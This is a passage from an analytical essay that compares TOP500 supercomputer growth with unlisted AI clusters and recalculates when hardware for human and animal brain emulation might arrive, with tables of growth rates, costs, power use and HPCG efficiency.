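The slowdown has so far been measured only among machines whose owners submitted a Linpack score to the TOP500. Meanwhile, companies have built clusters of AI chips that would outrank every machine on the list, and most of these companies never submit a score. A rough conversion suggests that the performance of the largest computer, listed or not, has grown at nearly the old rate since 2018. Most of that growth came from larger budgets, because the efficiency of AI chips has improved only slightly faster than that of the listed machines.

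### Who is missing

According to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies stay off the list because running Linpack takes machine time and engineers away from paying work, and because competitors can learn how large a cluster is from its published score. Some companies submit anyway, including Microsoft, whose Eagle system, part of its cloud service, ranked fifth in November 2025 with 561 petaflops, according to insideHPC.

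Chinese owners stopped submitting their supercomputers to the TOP500 list in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions. insideHPC reported in 2025 that China was known to have several exascale-class systems outside the list. LineShine's entry in June 2026 was an exception, and TOP500 notes that no other large Chinese system has followed. Some American scientific machines are also missing. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as a boycotter.

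Adding the known Chinese scientific machines to the list might move the first exaflops about a year earlier, but it would not change the growth curve much. AI clusters are a far larger omission. 翁 cites an estimate that the world's installed AI computing capacity equals that of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the dominant AI chip of 2024.

According to a Network World report that 翁 cites, the TOP500's organizers took the record-low number of new machines in November 2026 as a sign that growth had moved to AI factories, and from capability systems to capacity systems. A capability system is built to run one very large problem, and a capacity system to run many smaller jobs at once.

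### Epoch AI's data

The most detailed public figures on AI clusters come from Epoch AI, a research organization. For its 2025 study, Pilz and colleagues searched the web for reports of AI supercomputers, used a language model to extract the machines' names, and checked each one by hand. They also took machines from the TOP500 and other lists. They included a system if it was on a single campus, used chips suited to training AI models, and was at least 1% as fast as the leading system of its time.

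The growth rates come from lines fitted to 57 systems that started running between 2019 and early 2025 and ranked in the world's top ten at the time. Speed is each chip's advertised maximum times the number of chips. Power and cost are mostly estimates based on chip counts, and the cost estimates could be wrong by a factor of three.

The study covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about 43% of Meta's computing, less than 4% of Google's own AI chips, and none of Apple's computing. One unknown cluster could change which system ranked first in a given year. The 90% confidence interval for yearly growth, a factor of 2.4 to 2.7, doesn't account for these omissions.

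Epoch AI has since replaced this dataset with one that uses satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, the new dataset covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It shows even faster growth, with the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

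The table compares these rates with the TOP500's.

| Computers | Arithmetic | Yearly growth factor | Decade time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 top system, 2018 to 2026 | 64-bit, measured | 1.41 | 6.7 years |
| TOP500 total, 2018 to 2026 | 64-bit, measured | 1.39 | 7.0 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 16-bit, theoretical | 2.5 | 2.5 years |
| Those owned by companies | 16-bit, theoretical | 2.7 | 2.3 years |
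| Those owned by governments and universities | 16-bit, theoretical | 1.9 | 3.6 years |
| Largest AI site, since August 2024 | H100-equivalents | 3.3 | 1.9 years |

The fitted lines rise faster than the record itself did, because they leave out machines built before 2019, several of which were well above the later trend. One was Summit, which led the TOP500 in 2018 and was still the leading AI supercomputer in 2019. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. It ran at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, 57 times Summit's 3.5 × 10^18. (A footnote in the study gives a speed for Summit ten times higher, which contradicts the main text.) A 57-fold rise between June 2018 and March 2025 is a tenfold increase every 3.8 years, close to the TOP500's rate before 2008.

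Pilz and colleagues compare the growth of AI supercomputers with that of the TOP500's top machine, whose score they say grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. That rate fits only the years since 2013. From the first list in 1993 to Frontier's debut in 2022, the top score grew by a factor of 1.78 a year, so the contrast with AI clusters is smaller than they suggest.

### Why the two sets of figures can't simply be joined

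The 64-bit numbers used in Linpack have about 16 significant digits. Training an AI model requires much less precision, and most developers use 16-bit numbers, which have about three digits, or 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process many more of them per second. AI chips also contain special units for multiplying matrices, which widened the difference between low-precision and 64-bit speed.

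No single factor converts Linpack scores to low-precision speed for every machine. Eagle scores only about 27% higher than Japan's Fugaku on Linpack, but its theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic is 29 exaflops, almost seven times Fugaku's 4.3. The gap is larger in 8-bit arithmetic because Fugaku has no chips designed for low precision.

Linpack scores are also measurements, while Epoch AI's figures are theoretical maximums. A listed machine has to work as one computer for the length of the test, but an AI site only has to be on one campus. Pilz and colleagues include systems whose internal networks may be too slow for large training runs. Several companies may also share a site, and Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2.

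### Colossus in 64-bit arithmetic

Eagle offers a way to estimate what Colossus would score on Linpack, since it also uses H100 chips and has a measured result. Its 8-bit speed is 29 ÷ 0.56 = 52 times its Linpack score. H100 chips run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit arithmetic, so Colossus has an 8-bit speed of 4.0 × 10^20 FLOPS, and

4.0 × 10^20 ÷ 52 = 7.7 × 10^18 FLOPS, or 7.7 exaflops.

The chip's specifications provide a check on the estimate of 7.7 exaflops. Nvidia rates the H100 at 67 teraflops for 64-bit matrix arithmetic, so 200,000 of them have a theoretical peak of 13.4 exaflops. A score of 7.7 exaflops would be 57% of that peak, slightly higher than Aurora's 51%. The main uncertainty is whether a cluster this large would run Linpack as efficiently as Eagle, which has far fewer chips.

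At 7.7 exaflops, Colossus would have been more than four times as fast as El Capitan, the TOP500's leader at the time, and it would still be first on the November 2026 list by a wide margin. The same method gives Colossus 2 about 58 exaflops, which is probably too high because Pilz and colleagues calculate H100-equivalents from a chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits. A new chip with twice the H100's 8-bit speed but the same 64-bit speed would count as two H100s, yet it would add no more to a Linpack score than one.

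The next table compares these estimates with the line fitted to the TOP500 leaders of 1993 to 2008.

| Date | Computer | 64-bit speed | Old trend | Trend ÷ speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Summit | 0.122 exaflops | 0.457 exaflops | 3.7 |
| March 2025 | Colossus | about 7.7 exaflops | 34 exaflops | 4.4 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | up to about 58 exaflops | 98 exaflops | 1.7 or more |
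| November 2026 | LineShine | 2.198 exaflops | 98 exaflops | 45 |

By this reckoning, the largest known computer fell behind the old trend by a factor of almost four between 2013 and 2018, then grew at roughly the trend's rate until 2025. Whether it has caught up since depends on the 64-bit speed of the newest chips. The top machine on the TOP500 list falls short of the old trend by a factor of 45, but the shortfall is much smaller for the largest computers of any kind.

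These figures depend heavily on precision, but growth from Summit to Colossus was similar in 16-bit and 64-bit arithmetic because Summit's chips already had fast low-precision units. Speed rose 57-fold in 16-bit and about 52-fold in 64-bit, using Summit's later score of 148.6 petaflops.

### Better chips and larger budgets

In the 2025 study, the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Faster chips therefore account for half of the growth in total speed, but that share overstates technical progress because newer chips also cost more and draw more power. Speed per dollar and speed per watt are better measures.

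The speed of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and their cost by a factor of 1.9. Speed per dollar therefore grew by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.9 = 1.32, or 32% a year. On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for 70% of the growth in speed. With a constant budget, a tenfold increase in speed would have taken 8.4 years, longer than it has recently taken at the top of the TOP500.

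The result is similar for electricity. AI supercomputers' speed per watt rose 34% a year, while that of the TOP500's leaders rose 29% a year between 2013 and 2026. But the power drawn by the leading AI systems doubled every year, while the power drawn by the TOP500's leaders grew 7% a year. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, seven times as much as LineShine.

Speed per dollar has improved faster lately. Epoch AI found that for AI chips it has risen by 49% a year since 2023, or tenfold every 5.8 years. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew by a factor of 2.5 a year after 2024, so spending must have grown by a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.68 a year. Larger spending therefore still accounts for more than half of the growth in computing power.

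Growing power use had also kept the leading supercomputers on trend until 2013. AI companies have increased their power use much further, but power limits them too. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, and they expect power to be the main constraint. Companies could spread the work over several sites, although a single tightly connected computation is harder to divide between sites than many separate jobs.

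### Publicly funded machines

The measured slowdown describes publicly funded scientific computers well. El Capitan, the largest public machine in the data, has a 16-bit speed of 4.4 × 10^19 FLOPS, which is 22% of Colossus's and about 13 times Summit's. On Linpack, El Capitan is 12 times as fast as Summit. The two machines entered the TOP500 almost six and a half years apart, so either comparison gives a tenfold increase about every six years. The study's growth factor for government and university systems is higher, at 1.9 a year, but it comes from a trend line that starts after Summit.

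Public laboratories fell behind because they spent less, although they got more computing per dollar. El Capitan cost about $600 million, while Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, or 12 times as much, for 4.5 times the 16-bit speed. However, the price of Colossus is uncertain, and national laboratories often receive large discounts. Researchers can rent commercial clusters, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips can be too expensive for academics, even for short periods.

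Linpack may also become a poorer measure of public machines. In *SC'25 recap*, an account of the year's main supercomputing conference, Lockwood (2025) writes that planners have to choose between designs that favor science and designs that favor AI, and are starting to choose AI. A laboratory that chooses AI could buy a machine that is much faster at low-precision work without a comparable rise in its TOP500 score.

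In computing generally, growth has slowed in performance per dollar and per watt, but not in the size of the largest installations. A forecast of the largest computer anyone will build therefore has to include AI clusters, but their growth can't be assumed in a forecast based on a fixed budget.

A brain model could use the AI chips' speed only if its equations stay accurate in 8- or 16-bit arithmetic and can be arranged as matrix multiplications, which these chips do fastest. The memory and network would also have to deliver synapse data and spikes quickly enough to keep the chips busy.

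## How many years does the slowdown add?

The fastest supercomputer is now about six years behind the old trend, and each further tenfold increase in speed adds roughly three more years to the delay. At that rate, a machine fast enough to run an electrophysiological model of a human brain in real time would arrive in about 2052 instead of 2034. The delay is longer for more detailed models. It also changes if the forecast is for the 500th-fastest machine, or for what a fixed budget can buy, rather than for the fastest machine.

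### The lag so far

Under the old trend, the top system's speed grew tenfold every D₀ years, starting from a speed F₀ at a date t₀. It would have reached any higher speed F after log₁₀(F ÷ F₀) tenfold increases. The lag is the time between that expected date and the date when a machine really reached F:

lag = actual date − [t₀ + D₀ × log₁₀(F ÷ F₀)].

The constants F₀ (Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflops) and D₀ (3.7 years) come from Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer trend. Their formula counts from the start of 2008, but Roadrunner's score dates from June, so setting t₀ to 2008.5 gives Roadrunner a lag of zero.

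Frontier, for example, entered the list at 1.102 exaflops, 1,074 times Roadrunner's speed. The base-10 logarithm of 1,074 is 3.03. The old trend took 3.7 years per tenfold increase, and 3.03 × 3.7 = 11.2 years, so on that trend a machine would have reached this speed in 2019.7. Frontier reached it at the end of May 2022 (2022.4), 2.7 years later. The table repeats the calculation for other machines that led the list.

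| Machine | Linpack speed at debut | Date on the old trend | Actual date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | 33.86 petaflops | 2014.1 | 2013.5 | −0.6 |
| Summit | 122.3 petaflops | 2016.2 | 2018.5 | 2.3 |
| Fugaku | 416 petaflops | 2018.1 | 2020.5 | 2.4 |
| Frontier | 1.102 exaflops | 2019.7 | 2022.4 | 2.7 |
| El Capitan | 1.742 exaflops | 2020.5 | 2024.9 | 4.4 |
| LineShine | 2.198 exaflops | 2020.8 | 2026.5 | 5.7 |

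The lag has grown unevenly. It hardly changed between Summit and Frontier, because the record rose ninefold in those four years, close to the old pace. In the next four years the record only doubled, and the lag grew by three years. A forecast based only on the years since Frontier would be very pessimistic, while one based only on the four years before it would show almost no slowdown.

Each speed has its own lag, even when the same machine reaches more than one. El Capitan first scored 1.742 exaflops in November 2024, according to Command Linux. A year later its owners remeasured it at 1.809 exaflops, as TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) reports. The second score has a lag of 5.4 years, because the old trend would have added the extra 4% within a few weeks. While a record stands, the lag for any higher speed keeps growing. By the November 2026 list, any speed above LineShine's was at least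 6.1 years late.

The result doesn't depend much on which version of the old trend we use. The line fitted to the leading machines of 1993 to 2008 rises tenfold every 3.6 years and puts LineShine 5.5 years behind. Counting unlisted AI clusters makes more difference. Colossus, at its estimated 7.7 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, was only about 2.4 years behind in March 2025.

### From lag to delay

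For speeds that no listed machine has reached, the calculation needs an assumption about future growth. Let F_now be the present record, t_now the date when a machine set it, and D₁ the new decade time. If growth continues at the new rate, a machine will reach speed F at

new date = t_now + D₁ × log₁₀(F ÷ F_now).

The old trend would have passed F_now first and then needed D₀ years for each further factor of ten:

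old date = old date for F_now + D₀ × log₁₀(F ÷ F_now).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the delay. The difference between t_now and the old date for F_now is the present lag, so

delay = present lag + (D₁ − D₀) × log₁₀(F ÷ F_now).

With LineShine as the present record, F_now is 2.198 exaflops and the present lag is 5.7 years. Since 2013, the top system's speed has taken about seven years to grow tenfold. With D₁ set to seven years, each further tenfold increase adds 7 − 3.7 = 3.3 years to the lag.

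For example, the old trend's speed for November 2026, about 98 exaflops, is 45 times LineShine's. The logarithm of 45 is 1.65, so the delay for this speed is 5.7 + 3.3 × 1.65 = 11.1 years, and a listed machine would reach 98 exaflops at the start of 2038. Today's record came six years later than the old trend predicted, and reaching the speed it predicted for today would take another eleven years.

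### New dates for each level of detail

The next table applies the formula to the roadmap's requirements. The old-trend dates are about half a year later than the roadmap's because the calculation starts in June 2008. The decimals make the arithmetic easy to check, but the forecasts are far less precise than they suggest.

| Level | Required FLOPS | Old trend | With D₁ = 7 years | Delay in years |
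|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019.6 | 2022.4 (reached) | 2.8 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2034.4 | 2052.1 | 17.7 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^25 | 2045.5 | 2073.1 | 27.6 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^26 | 2049.2 | 2080.1 | 30.9 |
| 8. Protein complexes | 10^27 | 2052.9 | 2087.1 | 34.2 |
| 9. Their distribution | 10^30 | 2064.0 | 2108.1 | 44.1 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^43 | 2112.1 | 2199.1 | 87.0 |

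Level 5 requires 10^22 FLOPS, which is 4,549 times LineShine's speed, or 3.66 tenfold increases. At 7 years per tenfold increase, that takes 25.6 years from June 2026, which is early 2052. The delay formula is consistent with this date, giving a delay of 5.7 + 3.3 × 3.66, or 17.7 years after rounding.

Level 4 is the only requirement that a listed machine has met. Frontier passed an exaflops less than three years behind the trend, which also resolves the hardware part of the IBM team's forecast for 2019. The roadmap lists 10^18 flops for level 4, but its own inputs multiply to 10^19, which no listed machine has reached. On the old trend, a machine would have reached that speed in early 2023, but at seven years per factor of ten, this would happen in early 2031.

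The same correction lowers the level 5 requirement from the printed 10^22 to 10^21, the product of the inputs. A machine would reach 10^21 in early 2045 instead of 2030, a delay of 14.4 years. Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusion that emulation at this level should be possible before mid-century therefore still holds, at least for a project that can use the world's fastest computer, although that computer would not meet the printed requirement until shortly after mid-century.

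Only part of each delay has already happened. At level 5, the present lag accounts for 5.7 of the 17.7 years, and the other 12 are a forecast. At level 6, the forecast part is 22 years, or four fifths of the delay. If the old growth rate returned tomorrow, the forecast part would disappear, but the 5.7-year lag would remain at every level, and supercomputers would reach 10^22 FLOPS in 2040.

The choice of LineShine as a starting point makes little difference. At the same rate of seven years per tenfold increase, the date for 10^22 FLOPS is 2051 starting from Tianhe-2's debut, 2052 from Summit's, 2050 from Frontier's and 2051 from El Capitan's. A single large purchase can move the record by a few years in either direction, so every date in the table is uncertain by at least that much, even if the growth rate is right.

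### How much depends on the new growth rate?

The decade time affects the dates far more than the starting machine does. The table shows the year, rounded down, in which the top system reaches each speed for several values of D₁.

| Required FLOPS | 3.7 years | 5.4 years | 6.6 years | 7 years | 7.4 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 |
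| 10^21 | 2036 | 2040 | 2044 | 2045 | 2046 | 2047 |
| 10^22 | 2040 | 2046 | 2050 | 2052 | 2053 | 2055 |
| 10^25 | 2051 | 2062 | 2070 | 2073 | 2075 | 2079 |
| 10^27 | 2058 | 2073 | 2083 | 2087 | 2090 | 2095 |
| 10^30 | 2069 | 2089 | 2103 | 2108 | 2112 | 2119 |

A decade time of 3.7 years would require an immediate return to the old trend, and the recent lists show no sign of one. The 5.4-year figure is the average between the debuts of Roadrunner and LineShine. That period includes five years of the old, faster growth, so 5.4 years is the optimistic end of the plausible range. Eight years would be the approximate decade time if the power supplied to leading machines stopped growing and only their efficiency improved.

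As D₁ rises from 5.4 to 8 years, the forecast date moves by about nine years for level 5 and about seventeen for level 6. The choice between the two levels makes a larger difference, 21 years at D₁ = 7. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) say that which biological details a faithful emulation needs is a central, unresolved question. Better measurements of supercomputer growth would not reduce the uncertainty about which level is needed.

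The growth rate makes little difference to the forecast date for targets within a factor of ten of today's record. A machine with 10^19 FLOPS arrives in 2030 or 2031 if performance takes anywhere from 5.4 to 8 years to grow tenfold.

### A mouse brain

Emulating a mouse brain at level 5 takes about 10^19 FLOPS, since a mouse has 0.1% as many synapses as a human. The old trend reaches that speed in 2023.3 and the new one in 2031.1, a delay of 7.8 years, which is less than half the delay for a human brain.

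The slowdown delays the mouse model less than the human model because the mouse model requires a speed close to what supercomputers reach now. LineShine is only 4.5 times too slow, so most of the mouse model's delay comes from the lag that has already built up. The human model requires three more tenfold increases in speed, each taking 3.3 years longer than before.

Macaques and cats fall in between, with 14% and 3% of the human number of synapses, according to the roadmap. On the old trend, hardware for a macaque would have come 3.2 years before hardware for a human, and hardware for a cat 5.6 years before. With D₁ = 7, the intervals are 6 and 10.7 years. At level 5, the hardware would then arrive in about 2046 for a macaque and 2041 for a cat.

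A more recent forecast gives a similar date for the mouse. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields*, Jun Igarashi estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034 and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. A human brain simulation would likely come later, but the forecast gives no latest date for it. The estimates also reflect trends in classifying cells, mapping connections and recording activity, so they don't test the hardware calculation separately. However, Igarashi made them after the slowdown had become visible in the data.

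### The 500th machine

Sandberg and Bostrom's curve for the entry level of the TOP500 rises tenfold every 3.92 years. They reasoned that a major research project would very likely have access to a listed computer, possibly shared with other projects, and that such a machine would cost around $10 million.

The old curve, again starting from June 2008, reached the present entry level of 2.857 petaflops in 2018.3. The lag is therefore 8.6 years, three years more than at the top. The old curve would have reached 10^18 FLOPS in 2028.3 and 10^22 FLOPS at the end of 2043. The new dates depend heavily on the period used to measure growth.

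| Growth measured from | Decade time | 10^18 FLOPS | Delay at 10^18 | 10^22 FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 7.4 years | 2045 | 17 years | 2075 |
| June 2013 | 9.1 years | 2050 | 22 years | 2086 |
| June 2018 | 14.0 years | 2062 | 34 years | 2118 |
| June 2021 | 19.7 years | 2077 | 49 years | 2155 |

Growth in the entry level has kept slowing, so a later starting point gives a later forecast date, and a constant rate describes the growth poorly. The last row is also based on little more than five years of data.

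These dates are also a poor guide to what a research group could obtain. El Capitan cost about $600 million, or some $340 per teraflops at its first score. At that price, $10 million buys 29 petaflops, ten times the speed of the 500th machine and enough for the top 100, where the threshold was 21.85 petaflops in June 2026 according to TOP500. A small buyer wouldn't get a national laboratory's price, but even at three times the price per teraflops, $10 million would buy a machine more than three times as fast as the 500th.

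In 2008, the 500th machine was a fair stand-in for a $10 million computer, but it no longer is. Its speed now depends largely on how long owners keep their machines and whether buyers of new ones submit scores. The entry-level curve has the largest delay of the three TOP500 curves, but it is the least useful for estimating when an emulation project could get the computing it needs.

### A fixed budget of $100 million

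Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so the old supercomputer dates apply both to the fastest machine and to a budget of $100 million. Leading machines have since become more expensive, so $100 million no longer buys the fastest one. The next table shows how much speed $100 million would have bought at each machine's cost per unit of speed. Frontier is assumed to have cost the same as El Capitan, because Hewlett Packard Enterprise built both for the Department of Energy.

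| Machine | Date | Linpack speed | Price | Speed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 2008.5 | 1.026 petaflops | About $100 million | 1.03 petaflops |
| Frontier | 2022.4 | 1.102 exaflops | $600 million, assumed | 184 petaflops |
| El Capitan | 2024.9 | 1.742 exaflops | About $600 million | 290 petaflops |

From Roadrunner to El Capitan, speed per dollar rose 283-fold in 16.4 years. The base-10 logarithm of 283 is 2.45, so speed per dollar grew tenfold every 16.4 ÷ 2.45 = 6.7 years. Ending at Frontier instead gives 6.2 years. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, the record speed itself grew tenfold every 5.1 years, faster than speed per dollar because the price of the record machine rose sixfold.

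The rise in budgets hid part of the slowdown. The old trend would have delivered 290 petaflops for $100 million in 2017.6, so on a fixed budget El Capitan's generation was 7.3 years late. The record holder at that time was only 4.4 years late. The 2.9-year difference comes from the sixfold larger budget, which is equivalent to 3.7 × log₁₀ 6 years of growth on the old trend.

Continuing from El Capitan at 6.7 years per factor of ten gives the following dates.

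| Required FLOPS | Old trend | $100 million | Record holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2019 | 2028 | 2022 (reached) |
| 10^22 | 2034 | 2055 | 2052 |
| 10^25 | 2045 | 2075 | 2073 |

The last two columns get closer together at higher speeds, which can't be right in the long run, because it would mean that record machines were becoming cheaper. They converge because the 6.7 years is based on the period since 2008, while the record holder's seven years is based on the period since 2013. Prices for only a few machines aren't enough to show how fast speed per dollar has grown since 2013 alone. If it has grown more slowly than the average since 2008, the dates for $100 million are too early.

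The price of El Capitan is approximate too. The decade time would be 7.2 years if the true price were 50% higher, and 6.2 years if it were a third lower. With decade times in that range, the $100 million machine for level 5 would arrive between 2052 and 2058.

Multiplying the budget by ten now saves 6.7 years, which is one decade time on the new trend, compared with 3.7 years on the old one. A project that spent $1 billion on its computer could have a level 5 machine in 2048. The roadmap's formula, with its budget error corrected, gave 2030 for the same project, so the delay is 18 years.

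### Why the commodity dates don't move

A slowdown on the TOP500 doesn't change the roadmap's dates for $1 million spent on ordinary computers (2042, 2068 and 2087 for levels 4 to 6). The formula for these dates uses no figures from the list and has computing power per dollar growing tenfold every 6.4 years.

The end of Dennard scaling may have slowed ordinary computers too, but estimating by how much would require price data. The extra time supercomputers now take to grow tenfold can't be applied to desktop machines.

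The slowdown has brought supercomputers down to about the roadmap's cautious rate. Their speed per dollar has grown tenfold every 6.7 years, compared with every 6.4 years in the roadmap. But the roadmap gave ordinary computers' prices in 2007 dollars, while the supercomputer prices above are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices rose by roughly 45% between the debuts of Roadrunner and El Capitan. Adjusted for that, El Capitan cost about $410 million in 2008 dollars, and the time for a tenfold gain falls to 6.3 years. The prices are too uncertain for the differences between 6.3, 6.4 and 6.7 years to be meaningful.

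The two formulas predict the level of speed per dollar as well as its growth. For late 2024, the cautious commodity formula predicts that $1 million buys 1.5 × 10^15 FLOPS, and the optimistic supercomputer price formula predicts 2.8 × 10^17. At El Capitan's price, $1 million bought 2.9 × 10^15. The commodity formula was too low by a factor of two, or nearly three after inflation, while the supercomputer price formula was too high by a factor of almost a hundred.

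If El Capitan's price per FLOPS fell tenfold every 6.7 years, $1 million would buy enough computing for level 4 in 2041, level 5 in 2068 and level 6 in 2088. All three dates are within about a year of the roadmap's commodity dates. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody can buy a six-hundredth of El Capitan for a six-hundredth of its price, and each doubling of the price per FLOPS would delay the dates by two years. El Capitan is also a supercomputer, so its price can't confirm a forecast about commodity computers. But for a fixed budget, the recent history of supercomputers supports the later of the roadmap's two columns of dates.

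### A fixed requirement and constant growth

All these dates assume that the required speed stays fixed. A better algorithm or a neuron model that needs less computation would bring them forward, and by more years now that growth is slower. Cutting the required computation tenfold used to save 3.7 years on the record holder's curve and now saves seven.

The calculation assumes that a brain model runs at the machine's full Linpack speed. If it ran at a tenth of that speed, the forecast date would be seven years later. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors, ahead of raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains. A brain model is therefore likely to run well below the Linpack speed.

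HPCG, the benchmark that depends on memory access, gives a rough worst case. Summit led that ranking in June 2018 with 2.93 petaflops, according to Strohmaier's slides, and LineShine leads it now with 22 petaflops. Speed on HPCG therefore grew 7.5-fold in eight years, a rate of tenfold every 9.1 years, while Linpack speed grew tenfold every 6.4 years between the same two machines. A level 5 model that never ran faster than HPCG would need 5.66 more factors of ten, which at 9.1 years each would take until about 2078. This date is closer to an outer bound than to a forecast, because a brain model could well use memory more efficiently than HPCG does, and 2018 to 2026 is a short period.

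Constant growth is an equally large assumption. If the efficiency of leading machines keeps improving by 29% a year, as it has since 2013, it will have risen almost 680-fold by early 2052, to about 35 teraflops per watt. A machine with 10^22 FLOPS would then draw about 280 megawatts. That is nearly seven times LineShine's power but slightly less than Colossus already uses, so the power requirement wouldn't rule out such a machine.

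The level 6 date is harder to defend. Reaching 10^25 FLOPS in 2073 would require a roughly 140,000-fold improvement in efficiency, and the machine would still draw 1.3 gigawatts. No existing chip technology offers a path to that improvement. A successor to silicon might restore faster growth, or physical limits might end growth altogether, but a formula with a constant D₁ can't represent either outcome. The level 6 date and those below it in the table are best read as showing how long it would take to reach those speeds at the present pace.

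### Running slower than real time

The dates also assume that the emulation runs in real time. If each simulated second can take ten seconds to compute, the required speed falls by a factor of ten. This brings the date forward by the time supercomputers take to become ten times faster, which is now seven years on the trend for the world's fastest machine.

| Slowdown factor | Computing time for one simulated hour | Level 5 | Level 6 |
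|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 2052 | 2073 |
| 10 | 10 hours | 2045 | 2066 |
| 100 | 4 days | 2038 | 2059 |
| 1,000 | 6 weeks | 2031 | 2052 |
| 10,000 | 14 months | 2022 (reached) | 2045 |

LineShine could run a level 5 model about 4,500 times slower than real time if it had enough memory. Simulating one second of brain activity would take 76 minutes, and simulating one day would take more than twelve years.

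A project could keep to the roadmap's original schedule by running the model slower than real time. At level 5, the delay of 17.7 years is 2.54 decade times (the time computing power takes to grow tenfold), so the model would have to run about 10^2.54, or 340, times slower. A machine on the new trend could then start running it in 2034, as first forecast, with each simulated second taking almost six minutes. At level 6, keeping the original date would require a slowdown factor of about 8,900, or two and a half hours per simulated second.

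Whether that slowdown is acceptable depends on the purpose. A researcher could wait a day for a few simulated seconds, which are enough to compare a model's activity with a recording from a real brain. At a slowdown factor of 340, a conversation would be impossible, and a simulated month of learning would take 28 years. Experiments on learning might instead call for an emulation that runs faster than a brain. At ten times real time, a level 5 model needs 10^23 FLOPS, which the top system reaches in 2059.

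## Have real brain simulations fallen behind too?

Researchers have now run models with as many neurons as a human brain, a few years later than forecasts from before 2010 implied. The one human-scale run with a published speed was at least 65 times slower than a real brain. Slower supercomputer growth explains much but not all of the delay. Brain models also reach only 1% or 2% of a machine's Linpack speed, and each simulated synapse has needed more computing than IBM's team expected in 2009.

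### Where the computing time goes

Updating a simple spiking neuron takes little arithmetic, and most of the work begins when it fires. The program must then send the spike to every processor that holds one of the neuron's targets, and each of those processors must find the affected synapses in memory and adjust the target neurons' inputs. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe this last step as limited mainly by memory, because the targets are scattered and each memory access involves very little calculation.

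Computer networks also carry spikes inefficiently because the messages are so small. In Feng and colleagues' human-scale model on LineShine, each of the 294,912 processes sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages that average 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of roughly 4 to 8 kilobytes, and a 357-byte message uses about 4.4% of the link capacity that an 8-kilobyte packet would.

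Networks and memory have also improved more slowly than processors. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* (Igarashi, Yamaura and Yamazaki, 2019) compares the nodes (the computers that make up a supercomputer) of Japan's K computer with those planned for its successor, Fugaku. Each Fugaku node would have about 20 times the computing speed of a K node, 10 times the memory bandwidth and twice the network bandwidth. The speedup per node would therefore be about a tenth as large for a program limited by network bandwidth as for one limited by computing speed.

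### HPCG as a yardstick

HPCG, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, resembles a brain model more closely than Linpack does. Both benchmarks solve linear equations, but in HPCG each unknown appears in only a few of them, so the computer does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. The scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

| Machine | Linpack, petaflops | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG ÷ Linpack |
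|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Summit reached 2.4% in June 2018, so the share at the top of the list has since fallen by more than half. The best HPCG score has grown at a rate of tenfold every 9.1 years since then, and most of that growth came from Fugaku, which scored 5.5 times as high as Summit. LineShine, which entered the list six years after Fugaku, is only 37% faster than Fugaku on HPCG, although it is five times as fast on Linpack.

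We can't tell from HPCG whether growth in this kind of speed slowed in 2013, as it did on Linpack, because HPCG's organizers published their first list, with 15 entries, in 2014.

Two brain simulations with known operation rates suggest that HPCG is about the right benchmark. Feng and colleagues' program sustained 24.4 petaflops on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. Scaled to that share of nodes, LineShine's HPCG score is 17.9 petaflops and its Linpack score is 1,787 petaflops. Feng and colleagues also cite an estimate of 7.31 petaflops for a detailed mouse cortex simulation on 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes. Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), so its scaled scores are 14.7 petaflops on HPCG and 405 petaflops on Linpack. The two programs ran at 1.4% and 1.8% of the scaled Linpack scores,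 but within a factor of about two of the scaled HPCG scores.

### The largest simulations since 2009

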